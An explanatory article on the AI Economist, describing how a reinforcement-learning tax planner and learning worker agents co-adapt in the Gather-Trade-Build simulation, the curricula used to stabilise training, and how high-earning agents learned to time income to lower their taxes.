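# Co-adapting policy designers and learning agents in economic simulations

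## What do the planner and the agents each learn?

Some researchers study taxes and market rules by simulating a small economy in which both the rule-maker and the people under the rules learn. A program called the planner sets the rules, usually tax rates. Other programs, called agents, work, trade and pay the tax, and each adjusts its behaviour to make itself as well off as possible. The planner and the agents learn at the same time, by trial and error. When tax rates change, the agents gain more or less from working, so they change how they work, which alters what the rates achieve. This mutual adjustment is called co-adaptation.

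A prominent system of this kind is the AI Economist, from Salesforce Research and Harvard University. Zheng, Trott and colleagues introduced it in a 2020 preprint, *The AI Economist*, and published the journal version under the same title in 2022. Its planner faces an old problem in public finance. An income tax can raise money for people who earn little, but it also lowers the return on an extra hour of work, so a heavier tax may leave less to share out. Economists have exact answers for simple cases, notably the Saez formula, which assumes that each person makes a single choice of how much to work. Complete answers are hard to find once people trade with each other and earn over many years, and the simulation is meant to fill that gap.

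### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program through rewards rather than examples of correct answers. At each step, the learner receives an observation, takes an action and gets back a number called the reward. Over many repetitions, it shifts towards the actions that bring more reward in the long run. The designer sets the goal only by choosing the reward, so the learner may earn a high reward in ways the designer never thought of.

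A learner's behaviour policy is its rule for choosing actions from what it observes. (Papers usually shorten this to "policy", which is confusing when a learner's action is to choose an economic policy.) In the AI Economist, each behaviour policy is a neural network that takes in the observation and outputs a probability for every available action. The program then draws an action at random according to those probabilities. Without some randomness, an agent that had found a tolerable way to earn a living would never discover a better one. After each batch of experience, the training algorithm compares the reward that followed an action with the reward the learner had predicted, and adjusts the network to make actions more likely if they led to more reward than predicted. All the agents share one network, but they behave differently because each feeds it different observations.

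The revised preprint, *The AI Economist* by Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), gives a discount factor of 0.998 per step, so later rewards count for a little less than immediate ones. A reward one tax year (100 steps) away keeps about 82 per cent of its value, and a reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 14 per cent. The agents therefore have good reason to plan across tax years.

### One problem inside another

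The planner's task has the agents' task nested inside it. The planner should find the tax rates that maximise social welfare, subject to the condition that every agent does what is best for itself under those rates. In symbols:

$$\max_{\pi_p} \; W(\pi_p, \pi^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi_i^* \in \arg\max_{\pi_i} \; U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^*, \pi_p) \;\; \text{for every agent } i$$

Here $\pi_p$ is the planner's behaviour policy, its way of setting rates, and $W$ is expected social welfare. $U_i$ is agent $i$'s expected utility, given its own behaviour policy $\pi_i$, the other agents' policies $\pi_{-i}^*$ and the planner's policy. The constraint after "subject to" requires each agent to play its best response, the behaviour that gives it the most expected utility given the rules and the other agents' behaviour.

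A simplified economy in the 2021 preprint illustrates this constraint. A hundred agents each choose, once, how many hours to work. An agent's utility is its income after tax and transfers minus a cost of labour equal to 0.0005 times hours to the power 3.5. With no tax, an agent with an hourly wage of 10 does best by working about 32 hours, for an income of 318. Under a flat tax of 50 per cent, it does best by working about 24 hours, for an income of 241 (ignoring the one per cent of its own tax that it gets back as a transfer). A planner that had observed only the untaxed economy and treated the income of 318 as fixed would predict 159 in tax from this agent but collect about 121.

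Economists know this mistake from the Lucas critique, named after Robert Lucas, who gave the argument its best-known form in 1976. Relationships in past data reflect how people behaved under past policy, so they may shift when the policy changes, and a forecast that relies on them can fail just when a government needs it. Older economic simulations have a similar weakness. In a traditional agent-based model, the programmer writes the rules of behaviour, so an agent whose rule is to work 32 hours will do so at any tax rate.

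The main reason for letting the agents learn is that they can then adapt to the policy. Zheng and colleagues write in the journal paper that their framework therefore does not suffer from the Lucas critique. That seems right insofar as the critique concerns fixed behaviour. But the agents' reactions still depend on a utility function and a list of possible actions that the designers wrote. If real taxpayers care about other things, or can respond in ways that the list omits, the simulation will still mispredict their behaviour. Zheng and colleagues also assume that taxpayers act rationally, on the ground that taxes are high-stakes and recur every year.

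The nested problem is close to a Stackelberg game, named after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who described it in 1934. A leader makes a move it cannot take back, and a follower sees it and reacts. The leader therefore has to predict the reaction before choosing its move. A government that sets a motorway toll, for instance, can only tell what the toll will bring in by working out how many drivers will switch to the back roads. In their 2020 preprint, Zheng and colleagues say only that their problem "has the flavor of" such a game. Their caution is fair, because their planner resets the rates every tax year in response to what the agents have done, instead of committing once. It also has several followers, and each agent's best response depends on what the others are doing. A full solution would need an equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing its behaviour alone.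 Zheng and colleagues describe computing such equilibria as out of reach for an economy this complex. They use trained agents in place of best-responding ones, with no proof that the trained agents have found the best response. The planner and the agents also train at the same time, which makes the learning unstable.

The planner's problem belongs to mechanism design, the study of how to choose the rules of a game so that self-interested players, who know things the designer doesn't, still produce the outcome the designer wants. An auctioneer, for example, has to set rules without knowing what a painting is worth to each bidder. Similarly, a tax planner doesn't know how skilled each person is. If it could observe how much each person was able to earn, it could tax that ability directly, and nobody could lower their bill by working less. Instead it observes income, which people can change.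 Earlier work on machine-designed auctions could often avoid simulating bidders who learn, because it looked for rules under which honest bidding was each bidder's best move. In The AI Economist, the agents' best move isn't known in advance, so they have to learn it.

### The rules of Gather-Trade-Build

Most of this learning happens in an economy called Gather-Trade-Build (Gather-and-Build in the 2020 preprint), a grid of 25 by 25 cells for four agents or 40 by 40 for ten. Certain cells produce wood or stone, one unit at a time. An agent collects the unit by stepping onto the cell, which then has a one per cent chance per step of producing another, so it takes a tax year on average to refill. Water, other agents and their houses block movement.

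Money enters the simulation when agents build houses, as if a wider economy outside it were buying the houses. An agent can use one unit of wood and one of stone to build a house where it stands, and it receives between 10 and 30 coins. The amount is the agent's build-skill, which stays fixed through the run. In the four-agent economy of the 2020 preprint, the amounts were 11.3, 13.3, 16.5 and 22.2 coins. A gathering skill also gives some agents a chance of a bonus unit when they collect wood or stone, but Zheng and colleagues found that it made no difference to the best behaviour in their settings.

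Agents can also sell wood and stone to each other, at whole-number prices from 0 to 10 coins. Sellers post asking prices, buyers post bids, and a trade goes through when a bid meets or exceeds an ask, at the price of whichever order came first. If two agents are already offering stone at 3 and 7 coins, and a third bids 8, the third buys the cheaper stone for 3. Both agents can gain from a trade because one agent might earn 22 coins by building a house from the same wood and stone that would earn another agent only 11.

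Everything an agent does takes labour. In Zheng and colleagues' 2021 settings, moving one cell takes 0.21 units, gathering takes 0.21, placing a market order takes 0.05 and building a house takes 2.1. These amounts are the same for every agent. An agent has 50 possible actions: moving in one of four directions, placing one of 44 market orders, building a house or doing nothing.

One run of the simulation, called an episode, consists of ten tax years of 100 steps each. On the first step of each year, the planner chooses a tax schedule, which sets a marginal rate for each of seven income brackets. Each rate must be a multiple of 5 per cent from 0 to 100, which allows about 1.8 billion schedules. The planner cannot change the bracket boundaries, which follow the 2018 United States federal income tax, with 1,000 dollars scaled to one coin. The lowest bracket ends at 9.7 coins and the highest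 begins at 510.3.

A marginal rate applies only to the income inside its bracket. Suppose the three lowest rates are 10, 10 and 20 per cent, and an agent earns 50 coins in the year. It owes 10 per cent on the first 39.5 coins and 20 per cent on the remaining 10.5, for a total of about 6 coins. At the end of the year, the simulation collects everyone's tax and redistributes the total in equal shares. If four agents together paid 40 coins, each receives 10, so the agent in the example gains about 4 coins overall.

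An agent's income is the change in its coins since the start of the tax year. Buying wood lowers an agent's taxable income by the amount it paid, and its stocks of wood and stone are untaxed until it converts them into coins. Agents cannot conceal income, so tax evasion is impossible. However, they have some control over which year their income falls in, so they can engage in tax gaming, which means shifting income between years to pay less tax in total.

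Zheng and colleagues ran the economy on two kinds of map. In Open-Quadrant, passages connect four regions with different mixes of wood and stone. In Split-World, which always has ten agents, water cuts the map in two. The top half has both materials and the bottom half has only stone, so agents that start there must buy wood to build.

### What each side observes

An agent knows its own circumstances well and the rest of the economy only roughly. The planner observes everyone's possessions and earnings but not their ability.

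| | An agent observes | The planner observes |
|---|---|---|
| Map | An 11-by-11 window around itself | Nothing in the 2022 version; the whole map in the 2020 version |
| Coins, wood and stone | Its own | Everyone's |
| Skill | Its own | Nobody's |
| Market | Open orders, average prices, number of trades | The same |
| Tax rates | The current schedule | The current schedule |
| Last year's incomes | A sorted list without names | Each agent's income |

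After the first version, the planner no longer sees the map, because pilot experiments showed that performance did not change without it. The planner also cannot see the agents' skill values, which matters more. An agent that earns 40 coins may have built four houses at 10 coins each or two at 20. Both agents owe the same tax, although one worked about twice as hard.

In principle, a planner could partly get around this, because it observes inventories at every step and its network has a memory. If an agent's wood and stone each drop by one as its coins rise by 22, the planner could infer a good deal about that agent's build-skill. It is hard to know whether the trained network uses this information. It could not use it to tax a particular agent, since the same schedule applies to everyone.

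### What each side maximises

An agent's utility at any moment is

$$u = \frac{C^{1-\eta} - 1}{1-\eta} - L$$

where $C$ is the number of coins it holds, after taxes and transfers, and $L$ is all the labour it has done since the episode began. The constant $\eta$, set at 0.23, governs how fast extra coins lose their value. One more coin adds about 0.59 to the utility of an agent that holds 10 coins, 0.35 to that of an agent with 100, and 0.20 to that of an agent with 1,000. The agent's reward at each step is the change in its utility since the step before. Walking across the map thus brings a string of small losses, and the gain comes only when the agent sells something or finishes a house.

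An example with these numbers shows how a tax rate can change a single decision. Two of four agents each have 100 coins and the materials for one house, for which the weaker builder would get 11.3 coins and the stronger 22.2. Without tax, the house is worth about 3.9 units of utility to the weaker builder, well above the 2.1 units lost to the labour of building it. At a marginal tax rate of 70 per cent, the weaker builder nets 5.4 coins, including the quarter of its own tax that comes back as a transfer. Those coins are worth about 1.9 units, so it is better off idle. The stronger builder nets 10.5 coins, worth about 3.6 units, and builds. The agents never do this calculation explicitly. If they learn this behaviour, it is because idling under such rates has brought more reward than building.

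The planner's reward is the change in a social welfare function, a formula that scores the whole economy. Zheng and colleagues trained their 2020 planner on equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins all agents hold. Equality comes from the Gini index, a standard measure of how unevenly a sum is spread:

$$\text{equality} = 1 - \frac{N}{N-1}\,\text{gini}, \qquad \text{gini} = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |C_i - C_j|}{2N \sum_i C_i}$$

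with $N$ the number of agents. Equality is 1 when everyone holds the same amount and 0 when one agent holds everything.

Suppose four agents hold 10, 20, 30 and 140 coins. Productivity is 200, the Gini index is 0.5 and equality is 0.33, so the planner's score is about 67. Now suppose a tax discourages some work but spreads the coins more evenly, leaving the agents with 30, 35, 40 and 75. Productivity falls by a tenth to 180, but equality rises to 0.74, so the planner's score doubles to 133.

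With four agents, the planner's score multiplies out to 2 times the coins of the poorest agent, plus 4/3 times those of the second poorest, plus 2/3 times those of the second richest. The richest agent's coins have zero weight, so an extra coin for that agent raises the score only if taxes or trade move it to someone else. The formula also leaves out labour, so an economy of exhausted agents gets the same score as one of rested agents with the same coins.

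The other objective does count labour. It is an average of the agents' utilities, weighted in inverse proportion to their coins. With holdings of 10, 20, 30 and 140, the poorest agent's utility gets 52.5 per cent of the weight and the richest agent's just under 4 per cent. The journal paper, which trained separate planners on each objective, calls this one utilitarian. The term is loose, since classical utilitarianism weights everyone's utility equally, and "inverse-income-weighted utility" is clearer. The planner cannot observe how hard anyone works, but its reward under this objective still reflects labour, which helps in training, because the simulator knows every agent's labour and includes it in the score. A government that wanted to train a planner on real taxpayers would have to estimate that part of the score.

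## Why does each side face a moving target, and how is training kept stable?

A single worker and a flat tax are enough to show the difficulty. The worker chooses an amount of labour $l$, earns one coin per unit of it and pays a share $t$ of those earnings in tax. Its utility is

$$u = (1-t)\,l - \frac{l^2}{2}$$

The first term is the income the worker keeps, and the second is the disutility of effort, which rises faster the more it works. A little extra labour adds $1-t$ per unit to income and $l$ per unit to disutility, so the worker stops at $l = 1-t$. It does 1 unit of work when untaxed and 0.6 at a tax rate of 40 per cent.

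Suppose the planner tries to raise as much revenue as possible and treats labour as fixed. The tax rate starts at 20 per cent, the worker does 0.8 units of labour and the planner collects 0.16. The planner then raises the rate ten percentage points at a time, and the worker adjusts after each increase.

| New rate | Forecast revenue, with labour unchanged | Revenue after the worker adjusts |
|---|---|---|
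| 30% | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 40% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 70% | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| 80% | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0 |

Beyond 50 per cent, each tax increase brings in less revenue than the one before. The planner still raises the rate because it always forecasts that the next increase will bring in more than it currently collects. The rate eventually reaches 100 per cent, where the worker does no work.

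A planner that accounts for the worker's response maximises $t(1-t)$ instead. A small increase in the rate adds revenue in proportion to $1-t$ from existing work and loses revenue in proportion to $t$ because the worker does less. These effects balance at a rate of 50 per cent, where revenue peaks at 0.25. The Saez formula includes the same two effects, usually called mechanical and behavioural. It represents the behavioural effect with the elasticity, which is the percentage change in income when the share kept after tax rises by one per cent. The elasticity here is 1. For any constant elasticity $e$, the revenue-maximising flat rate is $1/(1+e)$.

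### Two learners, each changing the other's problem

A planner that learns by trial and error can mistakenly treat labour as fixed, even if it isn't programmed to. If the worker changes its behaviour policy only gradually, over many episodes, then within any one episode it does the same amount of work whatever tax rate the planner tries. With labour at 0.5, a rate of 40 per cent yields revenue of 0.20 and a rate of 60 per cent yields 0.30, so the planner learns to raise the rate. Slowing the planner down only delays its rise to 100 per cent, because the higher rate yields more in each comparison as long as the worker does any work.

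Each side faces a moving target because the other side is also learning, a problem known as non-stationarity. Reinforcement learning works best when the same action in the same situation keeps producing the same distribution of results, because past experience is then a fair guide to the future. Zheng and colleagues point out that successes such as AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go, trained under a fixed reward function. In their own system, the reward function changes with the tax rates. An agent that learned under low taxes to expect a certain reward from building will receive less when taxes rise, and the training algorithm will count the shortfall against whatever the agent did.

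The planner has the same problem with the agents. A schedule may score well before the agents adjust to it and badly afterward, and the planner has no direct way to tell whether the schedule was poor or the agents were still learning. Both sides also take random actions to explore, and each can treat the other's random actions as a property of the environment.

The agents are also moving targets for each other. In the four-agent economy, Zheng and colleagues found that the two weakest builders earned less when the planner raised the tax rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins, although both earned far less than 204. The strongest builder, whose income did reach that bracket, bought less wood and stone, and prices fell. A tax rate can therefore change an agent's best behaviour even when it applies only to other agents' income.

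Training can also be unstable when the planner has no neural network and just applies the Saez formula. Zheng and colleagues used such a planner as a comparison. It recomputes tax rates from the agents' recent incomes, the agents respond, and their new incomes go into the next calculation. When Zheng and colleagues tried to estimate a separate elasticity for each income level, the estimates were so noisy that they made training unstable, so they used a single elasticity for everyone. In the flat-tax example, if the estimated elasticity swings between 0.5 and 2, the recommended rate swings between 67 and 33 per cent, and each swing changes the incomes used for the next estimate.

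Letting only one side learn at a time would stop the target moving, but it has drawbacks whichever side is held fixed. If the agents are frozen, the planner again treats labour as fixed, and Zheng and colleagues say in the 2020 preprint that there is "little point" in training a planner that way. Fully retraining the agents for every schedule the planner wants to test would be sound, but it would take too much computation. If each retraining took 50 million steps, a billion steps would cover only 20 of about 1.8 billion schedules.

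### How agents learn to do nothing

When both sides train together, the agents at first face an untrained planner that sets rates more or less at random. This causes the most trouble for agents that haven't yet learned to earn.

In Gather-Trade-Build, a tax can discourage agents from building houses before they have learned to do it efficiently. The weakest builder in the four-agent economy gets 11.3 coins for a house, which are worth about 8.4 units of utility if it has no coins yet. If it needs 20 moves to find wood and stone, it spends 6.7 units of labour on moving, gathering and building, so it gains 1.7 units overall. At a tax rate of 50 per cent, it keeps about 7 coins, including the transfer. These are worth 5.8 units, so building the house leaves it 0.9 units worse off. A practised agent that needs only 10 moves would still gain, but a beginner has no way of knowing that.

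The timing of the tax makes learning harder for agents. An agent receives its coins when it builds but pays the tax at the end of the year, which may be 99 steps later. If tax rates change sharply from year to year, an agent that does the same work each year gets very different results. Zheng and colleagues describe this as noisy feedback from an untrained planner, and found it especially harmful early in training.

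Doing nothing, by contrast, is safe, because an idle agent does no labour and still gets its share of the tax that others pay. Idleness is also hard to unlearn because the training algorithm is on-policy, meaning it learns only from what the current policy does. An agent that has nearly stopped working produces almost no experience of working, so even if taxes fell to zero, it would have little chance to learn from the change. The planner is then stuck as well, since no tax schedule has much effect when nobody earns.

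### First, an economy without tax

Zheng and colleagues therefore begin with the agents alone. For the first 50 million steps, equal to 50,000 full episodes, there is no tax. (The text of their 2021 preprint gives the same number, but its table of settings says 25 million.)

Even without tax, an untrained agent can lose by trying to earn. If it wanders for 40 moves before it builds, it has spent nearly 11 units of labour on a house worth 8.4. Experimenting loses on average, so agents may again settle on doing nothing. To prevent this, the simulation starts with a low labour cost and raises it to its full level over the phase. While the labour cost is low, wandering does little harm and each coin is almost pure gain, so the agents discover that they can earn by gathering, selling and building. As the labour cost rises, they have a reason to cut wasted steps, and by then they already have a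 way of earning that they can improve.

Researchers call this method curriculum learning. The learner starts with an easy version of the task, which gets harder as the learner improves. The AI Economist uses two more curricula, one on tax rates and one on the planner's randomness, in the billion steps that follow, when the agents pay tax.

### Then taxes, low and random

At the start of the taxed phase, the planner cannot set any rate above 10 per cent. The program enforces this with a mask, which gives forbidden actions a probability of zero. Rates are multiples of 5 per cent, so only 0, 5 and 10 per cent are available at first, and the number of possible schedules drops from 1.8 billion to 2,187. In the 2021 settings, the cap then rises to 100 per cent over 27 million steps. If the rise is steady, one more rate becomes available every 1.5 million steps. The agent that needed 20 moves to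 build its house still gains 1.2 units under the highest initial tax, so it has a reason to keep building.

The planner's randomness is deliberate in this period. Zheng and colleagues add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out the planner's choices are:

$$\text{entropy}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi(a \mid o)\right]$$

Here $\pi(a \mid o)$ is the probability of choosing action $a$ after observation $o$. For each bracket the planner has 22 options: 21 rates and leaving the rate as it is. The entropy is 3.09 if the planner chooses among them evenly, about 0.63 if it gives one rate a probability of 90 per cent and spreads the rest evenly, and zero if it is certain. With a large enough bonus, the planner scores best by choosing almost at random, regardless of the effect on social welfare. The program then shrinks the bonus over the first 50 million steps, which leaves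 the planner freer to favour the schedules that work. This method is called entropy regularisation. The agents also get a bonus, which keeps them from settling too early on a single way of earning.

Random taxes can disrupt training or help stabilize it, depending on what the agent has already learned. If an agent faces random high taxes before it can earn, it learns that work is pointless. Once it has a working routine, it can learn from the same taxes when to work more and when to work less.

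The training settings also let the agents learn faster than the planner. In each round, the program runs 30 copies of the economy for 200 steps, then updates the agents' network 40 times and the planner's four times, with smaller adjustments for the planner. Zheng and colleagues don't list this among their remedies, but it should help the agents keep up with the planner. It also suits the amount of data available for each side, since a round with four agents produces 24,000 agent actions but only 60 tax schedules.

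### Why random rates help the planner

Each agent observes the current tax schedule and the marginal rate at the income it has earned so far that year, so it doesn't have to work out its tax bracket. Under a constant tax, none of this information would be useful, so training would not push the agent's network to respond to it.

When rates are random, the worker's own reward gives it a reason to learn how to respond to each rate. Suppose the worker in the opening example faces rates drawn evenly between 0 and 100 per cent. If it always works the same amount, its best choice is 0.5 units of labour, for an average utility of 0.125. If it instead works $1-t$ units at each rate $t$, its average utility is 0.167, a third higher.

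Once the worker has learned to respond to the tax rate, the planner's experiments give different results. Against a worker stuck at 0.5, rates of 40 and 60 per cent yielded 0.20 and 0.30. Against a worker that reacts to the rate it observes, both yield 0.24, and 50 per cent yields 0.25. The planner still learns by trial and error, but each trial now includes the worker's reaction, because the worker reacts within the episode. The planner needs no theory of how people respond to taxes and no estimate of elasticity, but it does need agents whose learned reactions are close to their best responses at the rates it tries.

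In the 2021 preprint, Zheng and colleagues expect instability in the nested problem to depend on how well the agents satisfy the best-response constraint while the planner is learning. Their schedule tries to bring the agents close to satisfying it, over a wide range of rates, before the planner starts choosing in earnest. Then both sides learn together, and the agents only have to keep up with gradual changes.

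### What happened in training

Zheng and colleagues plot the planner's reward over training, averaged over ten runs that differ only in their random seed. Social welfare falls at first, while the cap is rising, as one would expect when an economy moves from no tax to arbitrary taxes set by a planner that is still close to random. Welfare swings a good deal in early training, even with all the safeguards in place. At roughly 30 million steps the planner in effect begins to optimise, and welfare starts to rise. If that count begins with the taxed phase, as seems likely, the rise comes just after the cap is removed. The rise is uneven, but welfare ends above the level that any of the comparison tax systems reached.

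The tax schedule kept changing long after the early swings. Between 250 million steps and the end of training, the planner raised its rates on incomes below 9 coins and between 39 and 160 coins, and kept the others low. Incomes before tax hardly changed, while incomes after tax became more equal. Separate runs in the same economy ended with similar schedules, so the early swings do not seem to have made the runs diverge.

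The best evidence that the order of learning matters comes from runs in which Zheng and colleagues reduced the entropy bonus too quickly. The planner began to optimise before the agents were ready and failed to improve social welfare. They suggest that agents who still behaved poorly distorted the planner's reward. This fits the opening example, in which the planner learns the wrong thing from a worker that hasn't adjusted. But the journal paper reports the finding in one sentence, with no figures for how early is too early or how much welfare was lost. It also doesn't compare training with and without each of the three curricula. The results show that the full training method works in these economies, and give some reason to think that the planner's delayed start is essential. They provide much less evidence on whether the labour-cost schedule or the cap on rates is necessary.

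A larger model provides some support for training in stages. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a 2022 study by Curry and colleagues with 100 worker-consumers, 10 firms and a government that sets taxes. When all these agents learned independently from the start, they learned only trivial behaviour. They succeeded when Curry and colleagues trained the three groups in stages.

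### How the recipe changed after 2020

The 2020 preprint already had two phases, an entropy bonus for the planner, and a cap that started at 10 per cent. In it, Zheng and colleagues report that the bonus was necessary for good results. The main differences are in the timing.

| | 2020 preprint | 2021 preprint and journal paper |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the taxed phase | 400 million samples | 1 billion steps |
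| Cap on rates reaches 100% | By 54 million samples | After 27 million steps |
| Share of the taxed phase under a cap | 13.5% | 2.7% |
| Copies of the economy run in parallel | 60 | 30 |

The later recipe lifts the cap in half the time and leaves the two sides far longer to adapt to each other without it. The reasoning also changed. In 2020, random high taxes appeared mainly as a hazard that the cap was meant to soften. By 2021, Zheng and colleagues were using random taxes to train the agents, on a separate schedule. The two versions also differ in other respects, so comparing their results cannot show how much each change contributed.

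Zheng and colleagues tuned these curriculum settings by trying out combinations, partly with a systematic search and partly by hand, rather than deriving them from theory. Rawat lists sensitivity to such settings as a general weakness of reinforcement learning, along with the risk that a system settles on a poor solution without any visible sign. Researchers applying the AI Economist to a different economy would probably have to search for the schedule again. For example, an economy with higher labour costs might need a longer first phase before the agents could adapt to taxes.

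### Learning the response in advance, or as needed

The AI Economist's agents learn to react to a wide range of tax schedules before the planner starts to optimise, and the planner then uses those reactions. The agents cannot practise every schedule, because a billion steps contain only 10 million tax years, enough to cover fewer than one in 180 of the possible schedules even if none repeated. For the rest, they rely on the network to generalise from similar schedules. This is reasonable for small differences, since an agent hardly needs to behave differently at 45 per cent than at 50. It is less safe for unusual combinations of rates, and a planner searching for high scores may favour schedules where the agents react badly and welfare looks better than it would if they reacted well.

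Another method keeps the agents' response up to date by retraining them before each planner update. Rawat describes a 2025 system by Mi and colleagues in which a government sets policy for up to 1,000 simulated people. The program holds the government's behaviour policy fixed while the people learn, until they are close to their best response. It then holds theirs fixed, updates the government's, and repeats. To limit computation, the program has each person react to a summary of what the whole population is doing, instead of modelling every pair of people. Mi and colleagues report that the amount any person could gain by switching to a best response fell steadily during training. In a third group of methods, the planner calculates how its choices will alter the agents' learning.

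In the AI Economist, part of the agents' problem keeps changing even after they have learned to respond to the current tax rates. They see this year's schedule but not the rule the planner will use to set next year's. If an agent has the materials for a house in the last few steps of the year, whether it should build at once or wait for the new year depends on what it has already earned and on rates the planner hasn't set yet. The agent can only predict those rates from the planner's past behavior, which becomes a less reliable guide each time the planner updates that rule.

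## Which loopholes did the agents find, and why did they pay?

The most skilled agents in Gather-Trade-Build learned to time their income to reduce their taxes. They alternated between years of high and low income, which put more of their income in brackets with low rates, and paid less tax in total than they would have on a steady income. In their 2020 preprint, Zheng and colleagues call this tax gaming, and sometimes tax avoidance.

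Zheng and colleagues measured the gaming by comparing the total tax an agent owed over the ten years of an episode with what it would have owed if it had earned its average income every year. In the preprint's one example, from an economy where the planner had finished learning, the strongest builder's income swings widely from year to year, and its total tax is lower than the tax on the smoothed income. For the journal paper, they made the same comparison across the last 40 episodes of each of ten training runs. Gaming appeared under the learned tax schedule and the Saez formula, but not under a schedule copied from the 2018 United States federal income tax.

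### The arithmetic of uneven income

Suppose an agent will earn 200 coins over two years, and the tax is 50 per cent on the first 100 coins of each year's income and 10 per cent on anything above that. If the agent earns 100 coins in each year, it pays 100 coins in tax over the two years. If it earns all 200 in one year, it pays only 60, because the second 100 coins are taxed at 10 per cent. If the two rates were swapped, earning everything in one year would triple its tax from 20 coins to 60.

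| Tax schedule | Total tax on 100 coins, then 100 | Total tax on 200 coins, then 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on the first 100, 10% above | 100 | 60 |
| 10% on the first 100, 50% above | 20 | 60 |

The agent pays 40 coins less but gains only 30, because the four agents share the revenue equally and its own share falls by 10. The other three agents also lose 10 coins each.

If all four agents had the same income and all bunched it into one year, none would gain, because each would pay 40 coins less in tax and receive 40 less in transfers. But whatever the others did, each agent would be 30 coins better off bunching, so self-interested agents would all do it. In Gather-Trade-Build, the agents' incomes are far from equal. The strongest builder pays the most tax and the weaker agents depend on the transfers, so they lose money when the builder bunches its income.

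The general rule is that bunching pays where marginal rates fall as income rises. Take an agent that earns $z$ coins a year on average and moves $d$ coins from one year to another. If $T$ is the tax on a year's income and $\tau$ is the marginal rate, its saving is

$$2T(z) - T(z-d) - T(z+d) = \int_0^d \left[\tau(z-x) - \tau(z+x)\right] dx$$

When an agent shifts a coin of income from a lower-earning year to a higher-earning one, the coin is taxed at the rate for the higher income instead of the lower. If rates fall with each bracket, an agent therefore owes less tax on uneven income than on the same total earned evenly, or the same amount if all the income stays within one bracket. If rates rise with each bracket, uneven income never saves tax. Under the federal schedule, which rises from 10 per cent in the lowest bracket to 37 per cent in the highest, an agent that earns 150 coins in each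 of two years owes about 60 in total, while one that earns 300 and then nothing owes about 80.

This makes the result for the federal schedule weaker evidence than it seems. Under rising rates that stay the same every year, uneven income can never produce a saving, so Zheng and colleagues would have found none even if the agents had earned money at random. The Saez schedule has the reverse problem. If rates fall with income, any swing in an agent's income lowers its tax, even one caused by a wood shortage. The comparison with smoothed income doesn't show whether incomes swing more under falling rates than under rising rates or no tax at all, which would be more informative. The agents probably did learn to respond to the tax, since they could see the rates and their reward depended on what they kept, but some of the measured saving may be accidental.

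### Where the rates fell

The Saez formula produced falling rates in this economy because of the shape of the income distribution. Raising the rate on a low bracket collects more from everyone who earns above that bracket, but it only discourages people whose next coin falls inside it. The formula therefore sets lower rates at incomes that fewer people exceed. Zheng and colleagues capped the agents' skills, so the economy had fewer very high incomes than real economies often have, and rates fell towards the top. Because the formula assumes a single choice of how much to work, it has no term for income shifted between years.

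The planner's learned schedule had a less regular shape. In the journal paper's four-agent economy, the average rates were highest on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and lowest just below and just above that range. Bunching under a schedule like this helps some agents and hurts others. Suppose, using invented rates, that the tax is 10 per cent up to 40 coins, 60 per cent from 40 to 160, and 10 per cent from 160 to 500.

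| Average yearly income | Two-year tax if income is even | Two-year tax if one year has it all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8 | 28 |
| 100 | 80 | 80 |
| 160 | 152 | 92 |

An agent that averages 40 coins does better with a steady income, because an uneven one would push its good year into the expensive range. An agent that averages 160 saves 60 coins with an uneven income, because it pays for the expensive range once instead of twice. The break-even point is an average of 100. This would explain why only the high earners gamed the tax, although all the agents faced the same schedule.

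In the preprint, Zheng and colleagues attribute the gaming to lower top rates in both the learned and Saez schedules. That is a loose description of the learned schedule, which on average taxed incomes above 510 coins more heavily than either the Saez or the federal schedule did. The drop in rates that mattered for the gaming came at a lower income, about 160 coins.

The incomes in the journal paper fit this explanation. Under the learned schedule, yearly incomes between 204 and 510 coins were at least 64 per cent more common than under the other tax systems, and incomes above 510 were much rarer. Strong builders that were gaming the tax would benefit if their good years fell in that range, where the rate was low. But a low rate also encourages agents to work more, which alone could have moved incomes into the range.

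### Why uneven income costs the agents so little

Agents in Gather-Trade-Build can earn two years' income in one year and nothing in the next more easily than most people could. They have no rent to pay in the lean year, and working twice as hard is no more than twice as tiring for them.

An agent's utility depends on the coins it has accumulated since the episode began, while the tax depends on a single year's income. The agent has no living expenses, so a year without income does it no harm as long as its total ends up higher. Apart from the discount on later rewards, the order in which it earns the coins doesn't matter.

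Labour works the same way. Building 20 houses takes 42 units of labour whether the agent builds ten in each of two years or all 20 in one. For the worker in the earlier flat-tax example, however, disutility was half the square of labour, so one unit in each of two years would give a total disutility of 1, while two units in one year would give 2. That worker would benefit from doing all the work in one year only if the tax saving made up for the extra disutility.

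The rules also make it easy to move income between years, and Zheng and colleagues describe the agents as doing this by shifting their labour. An agent could gather untaxed materials in one year and build with them in the next. It could also buy the materials early. Wood and stone for ten houses cost 60 coins at 3 coins per unit, so an agent that buys them this year and builds next year moves 60 coins of taxable income into next year, compared with one that does all its buying next year. This is limited because an agent whose income falls below zero owes no tax but gets no refund.

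Some of the swings could arise without long-range planning, because an agent always sees its current marginal rate and can respond to it. Once it has earned more than 160 coins under the learned schedule, it keeps a larger share of each further coin, so it has a reason to keep working. When the new year begins, its taxable income resets to zero and it faces the higher-taxed range again.

All the agents share one network, so a trick that one of them discovers becomes available to the others. In the preprint, Zheng and colleagues give this as a general advantage of sharing, since it makes learning more efficient. A way of lowering tax therefore doesn't have to spread by imitation or through paid advisers, as it might among real taxpayers. The weaker agents won't necessarily copy it, because their observations differ. An agent with its own network could find the same trick from its own rewards,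 but it would have less experience to learn from.

### Holding back income to influence next year's rates

Agents who game the tax take the rates as given and change when their income arrives. Agents could also try to change the rates, which economists call the ratchet effect. In planned economies, for example, if a factory beat its production target, planners would raise the target for the following year, so managers learned to produce less than they could.

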